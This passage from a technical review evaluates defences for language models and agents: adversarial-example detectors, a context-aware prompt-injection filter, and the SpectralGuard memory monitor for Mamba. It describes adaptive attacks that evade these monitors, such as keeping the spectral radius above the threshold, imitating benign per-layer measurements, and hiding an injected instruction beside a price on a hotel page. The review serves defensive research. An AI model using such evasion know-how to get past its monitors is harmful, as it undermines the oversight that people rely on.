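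Clean accuracy here means the share of clean images that the detector accepts and the classifier labels correctly. At the FPR of 5% used to measure ASR, that share is between 87.4% and 92.4% on CIFAR-10 and between 89.0% and 94.0% on SVHN, depending on how many of the flagged clean images the classifier would have got wrong. An AUC close to 1 suggests that there may be room to lower the FPR, which could make the loss much smaller. But the paper reports no detection rates at an FPR below 5%, so a reader can't tell whether the detector would meet a limit of 1%.

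There is also good reason to doubt the robustness results. With VGG-13 on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 0% at a false positive rate of 5%, and the classifier's ordinary error was 5.8%. If these figures hold, the detector is robust on about 89% of images to changes of up to 16/255 per pixel. By Tramèr's argument, that implies a classifier with 89% accuracy under changes of up to 8/255. He cited only 79% for changes of up to 4/255, so the results more likely reflect a weak attack than a robust detector.

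The effect of the attacker's budget supports the same conclusion. Lapid and colleagues report that attacks generally succeeded less often when allowed larger changes. OPGD's success rate was at most 5% against any detector at the main limit of 16/255, but reached 17% at another limit. This pattern is one of the signs of a failing search mentioned earlier. The detectors had trained on changes of up to 16/255 and may have been worse at noticing smaller ones, but a larger budget still permits those smaller changes, and a better search would have found them.

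They also saw the attack stall after a few steps once the detector was retrained, and took this as a sign of resilience. The stall could also come from a problem that Athalye and colleagues found in other defences, where the gradient no longer leads to the adversarial examples. Attacks that use only the detector's scores, or that start from successful small changes, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

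Retraining on the new attack slightly weakened detection of the old one. The second training stage used OPGD images but no static PGD images. On 50 ImageNet classes, AUC against PGD fell from 1.00 to 0.95 for one design and to 0.98 for another. As with recalibration, the old attacks should stay in the training data.

### Adding context to the injection filter

If the existing features don't separate attacks from benign inputs, the developer has to find a measurement that does. The most useful measurements track something the attack depends on. Derya and Sunar tried this when they replaced JBShield with a detector that tracks a direction linked to refusal.

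The injection filter of Liu and colleagues is another example. The same instruction can be harmless in one document and an attack in another, so they added numerical features describing how a sentence relates to the user's request and the rest of the page. They tested the value of these features by training versions with less context. On AgentDyn, removing the surrounding document lowered task completion from 36.7% to 16.7%. Adaptive ASR also fell, from 8.6% to 4.9%, but only because the filter deleted so much that the agent could do little for either the user or the attacker. Removing the user's request lowered completion to 28.3% and changed adaptive ASR by about one point.

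Context therefore seems to have reduced false alarms more than missed attacks. The evidence has the same weaknesses as the threshold results. All versions ran at a threshold of 0.5, which may be stricter for some than for others, and the comparison relies on the unusually high completion rate of 36.7%. On AgentDojo, the versions differed by at most 6.6 points on any measure.

### Monitoring a model's memory

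*SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, 2026), a single-author preprint, proposes a monitor for Mamba, a language model that compresses everything it has read into a hidden state of fixed size. At each token, the model multiplies this state by a matrix. The matrix's spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, determines how quickly old information fades. About 82% of a signal can survive ten steps with a radius of 0.98, but less than 0.001% can with a radius of 0.3.

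An attacker can choose text that lowers the radius, making the model forget the question or the documents it needs. In one test, such text reduced the average radius from 0.98 to 0.32 and accuracy from 72.3% to 19.8%. Bonetto argues that filters that check only the model's output can miss this attack, and monitors the radius directly. The first version of the monitor checks one layer and raises an alarm when the radius falls below a threshold. The second combines measurements from all 24 layers with a trained classifier.

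| Monitor | Attacker | F1 | Detection rate | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | Static | 0.619 | 70% | 67% |
| One layer | Keeps the radius above the threshold | 0.370 | 30% | 32% |
| All layers | Static | 0.961 | 98% | 6% |
| All layers | Keeps the radius above the threshold | 0.950 | 96% | 6% |
| All layers | Imitates benign measurements across layers | 0.842 | 80% | 10% |

It would be easy to read these results as a good monitor that an adaptive attack broke, reducing F1 from 0.961 to 0.370, and that more layers then repaired. But the 0.961 belongs to the monitor that uses all layers. The one-layer monitor was poor from the start. A monitor that flagged every prompt would have had an F1 of 0.667 on this balanced test, better than the 0.619 that the one-layer version achieved against static attacks. (Its precision and detection rate imply an FPR of about 58%, not the 67% that the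 paper prints, but that is still close to chance.)

No threshold on that layer would have helped much against the adaptive attacker. The radius averaged 0.910 on attack prompts and 0.894 on benign ones, so the attacks looked slightly safer than the benign prompts. Bonetto set the one-layer threshold on held-out benign prompts. The improvement came from adding measurements and training a classifier on them, not from recalibrating with attack examples.

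The last row is the most informative because its attacker knows about the additional layers. In that test of 200 prompts, the monitor missed 20 attacks and flagged 10 benign prompts. The FPR differs from that in the two rows above, so part of the change in F1 may come from a different operating point or sample of benign prompts. Even an FPR of 6% is too high for a monitor that runs on all traffic, and F1 doesn't measure how many attacks it would catch at 1%.

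### Does the new measurement follow the attack?

Bonetto argues that an attacker who keeps the radius high also preserves the model's memory, which defeats the purpose of the attack. If so, no attack could be both effective and hidden. Bonetto acknowledges that the argument depends on an empirical assumption, that every serious attack on memory lowers the radius. An attacker might instead corrupt particular parts of the hidden state without changing the radius. The table of defence results also omits how much harm the evasive prompts still did, so some that escaped detection may have been failed attacks.

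The monitor may also have learned to recognise scrambled text rather than attacks. In the tests on models of different sizes, the benign prompts were Wikipedia text and the attacks were prompts with shuffled words, so a classifier could separate them by detecting the scrambling alone. When Bonetto tried a similar comparison on GPT-2, a control that used only the wording separated the two sets perfectly, so Bonetto drew no conclusion from that test. A fairer benign set would include harmless scrambled text, such as badly extracted tables or computer logs.

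Measurements like this one also require access to the model's internals, which customers who use it through an interface don't have. Reading all 24 layers increased the time for a batch of 32 responses from about 350 to 402 milliseconds.

### When a better detector isn't enough

An attacker who controls a hotel page can put an instruction in the same sentence as the price. A filter that works on whole sentences then has to delete both or keep both, and Liu and colleagues list this among the limits of their method. Neither a new threshold nor a better score for that sentence can remove the instruction and keep the price. The developer could make the filter work on smaller pieces of text, or restrict what the agent can do after reading the page.

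Liu and colleagues tested a defence of the second kind, Progent, which controls the agent's permissions. With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, it did about as well as their original filter, with an adaptive ASR of 7.8% and 62.0% of tasks completed. On AgentDyn, ASR was 8.2%, but the agent completed only 6.7% of its tasks, and runs took on average 2.7 times as long as with no defence.
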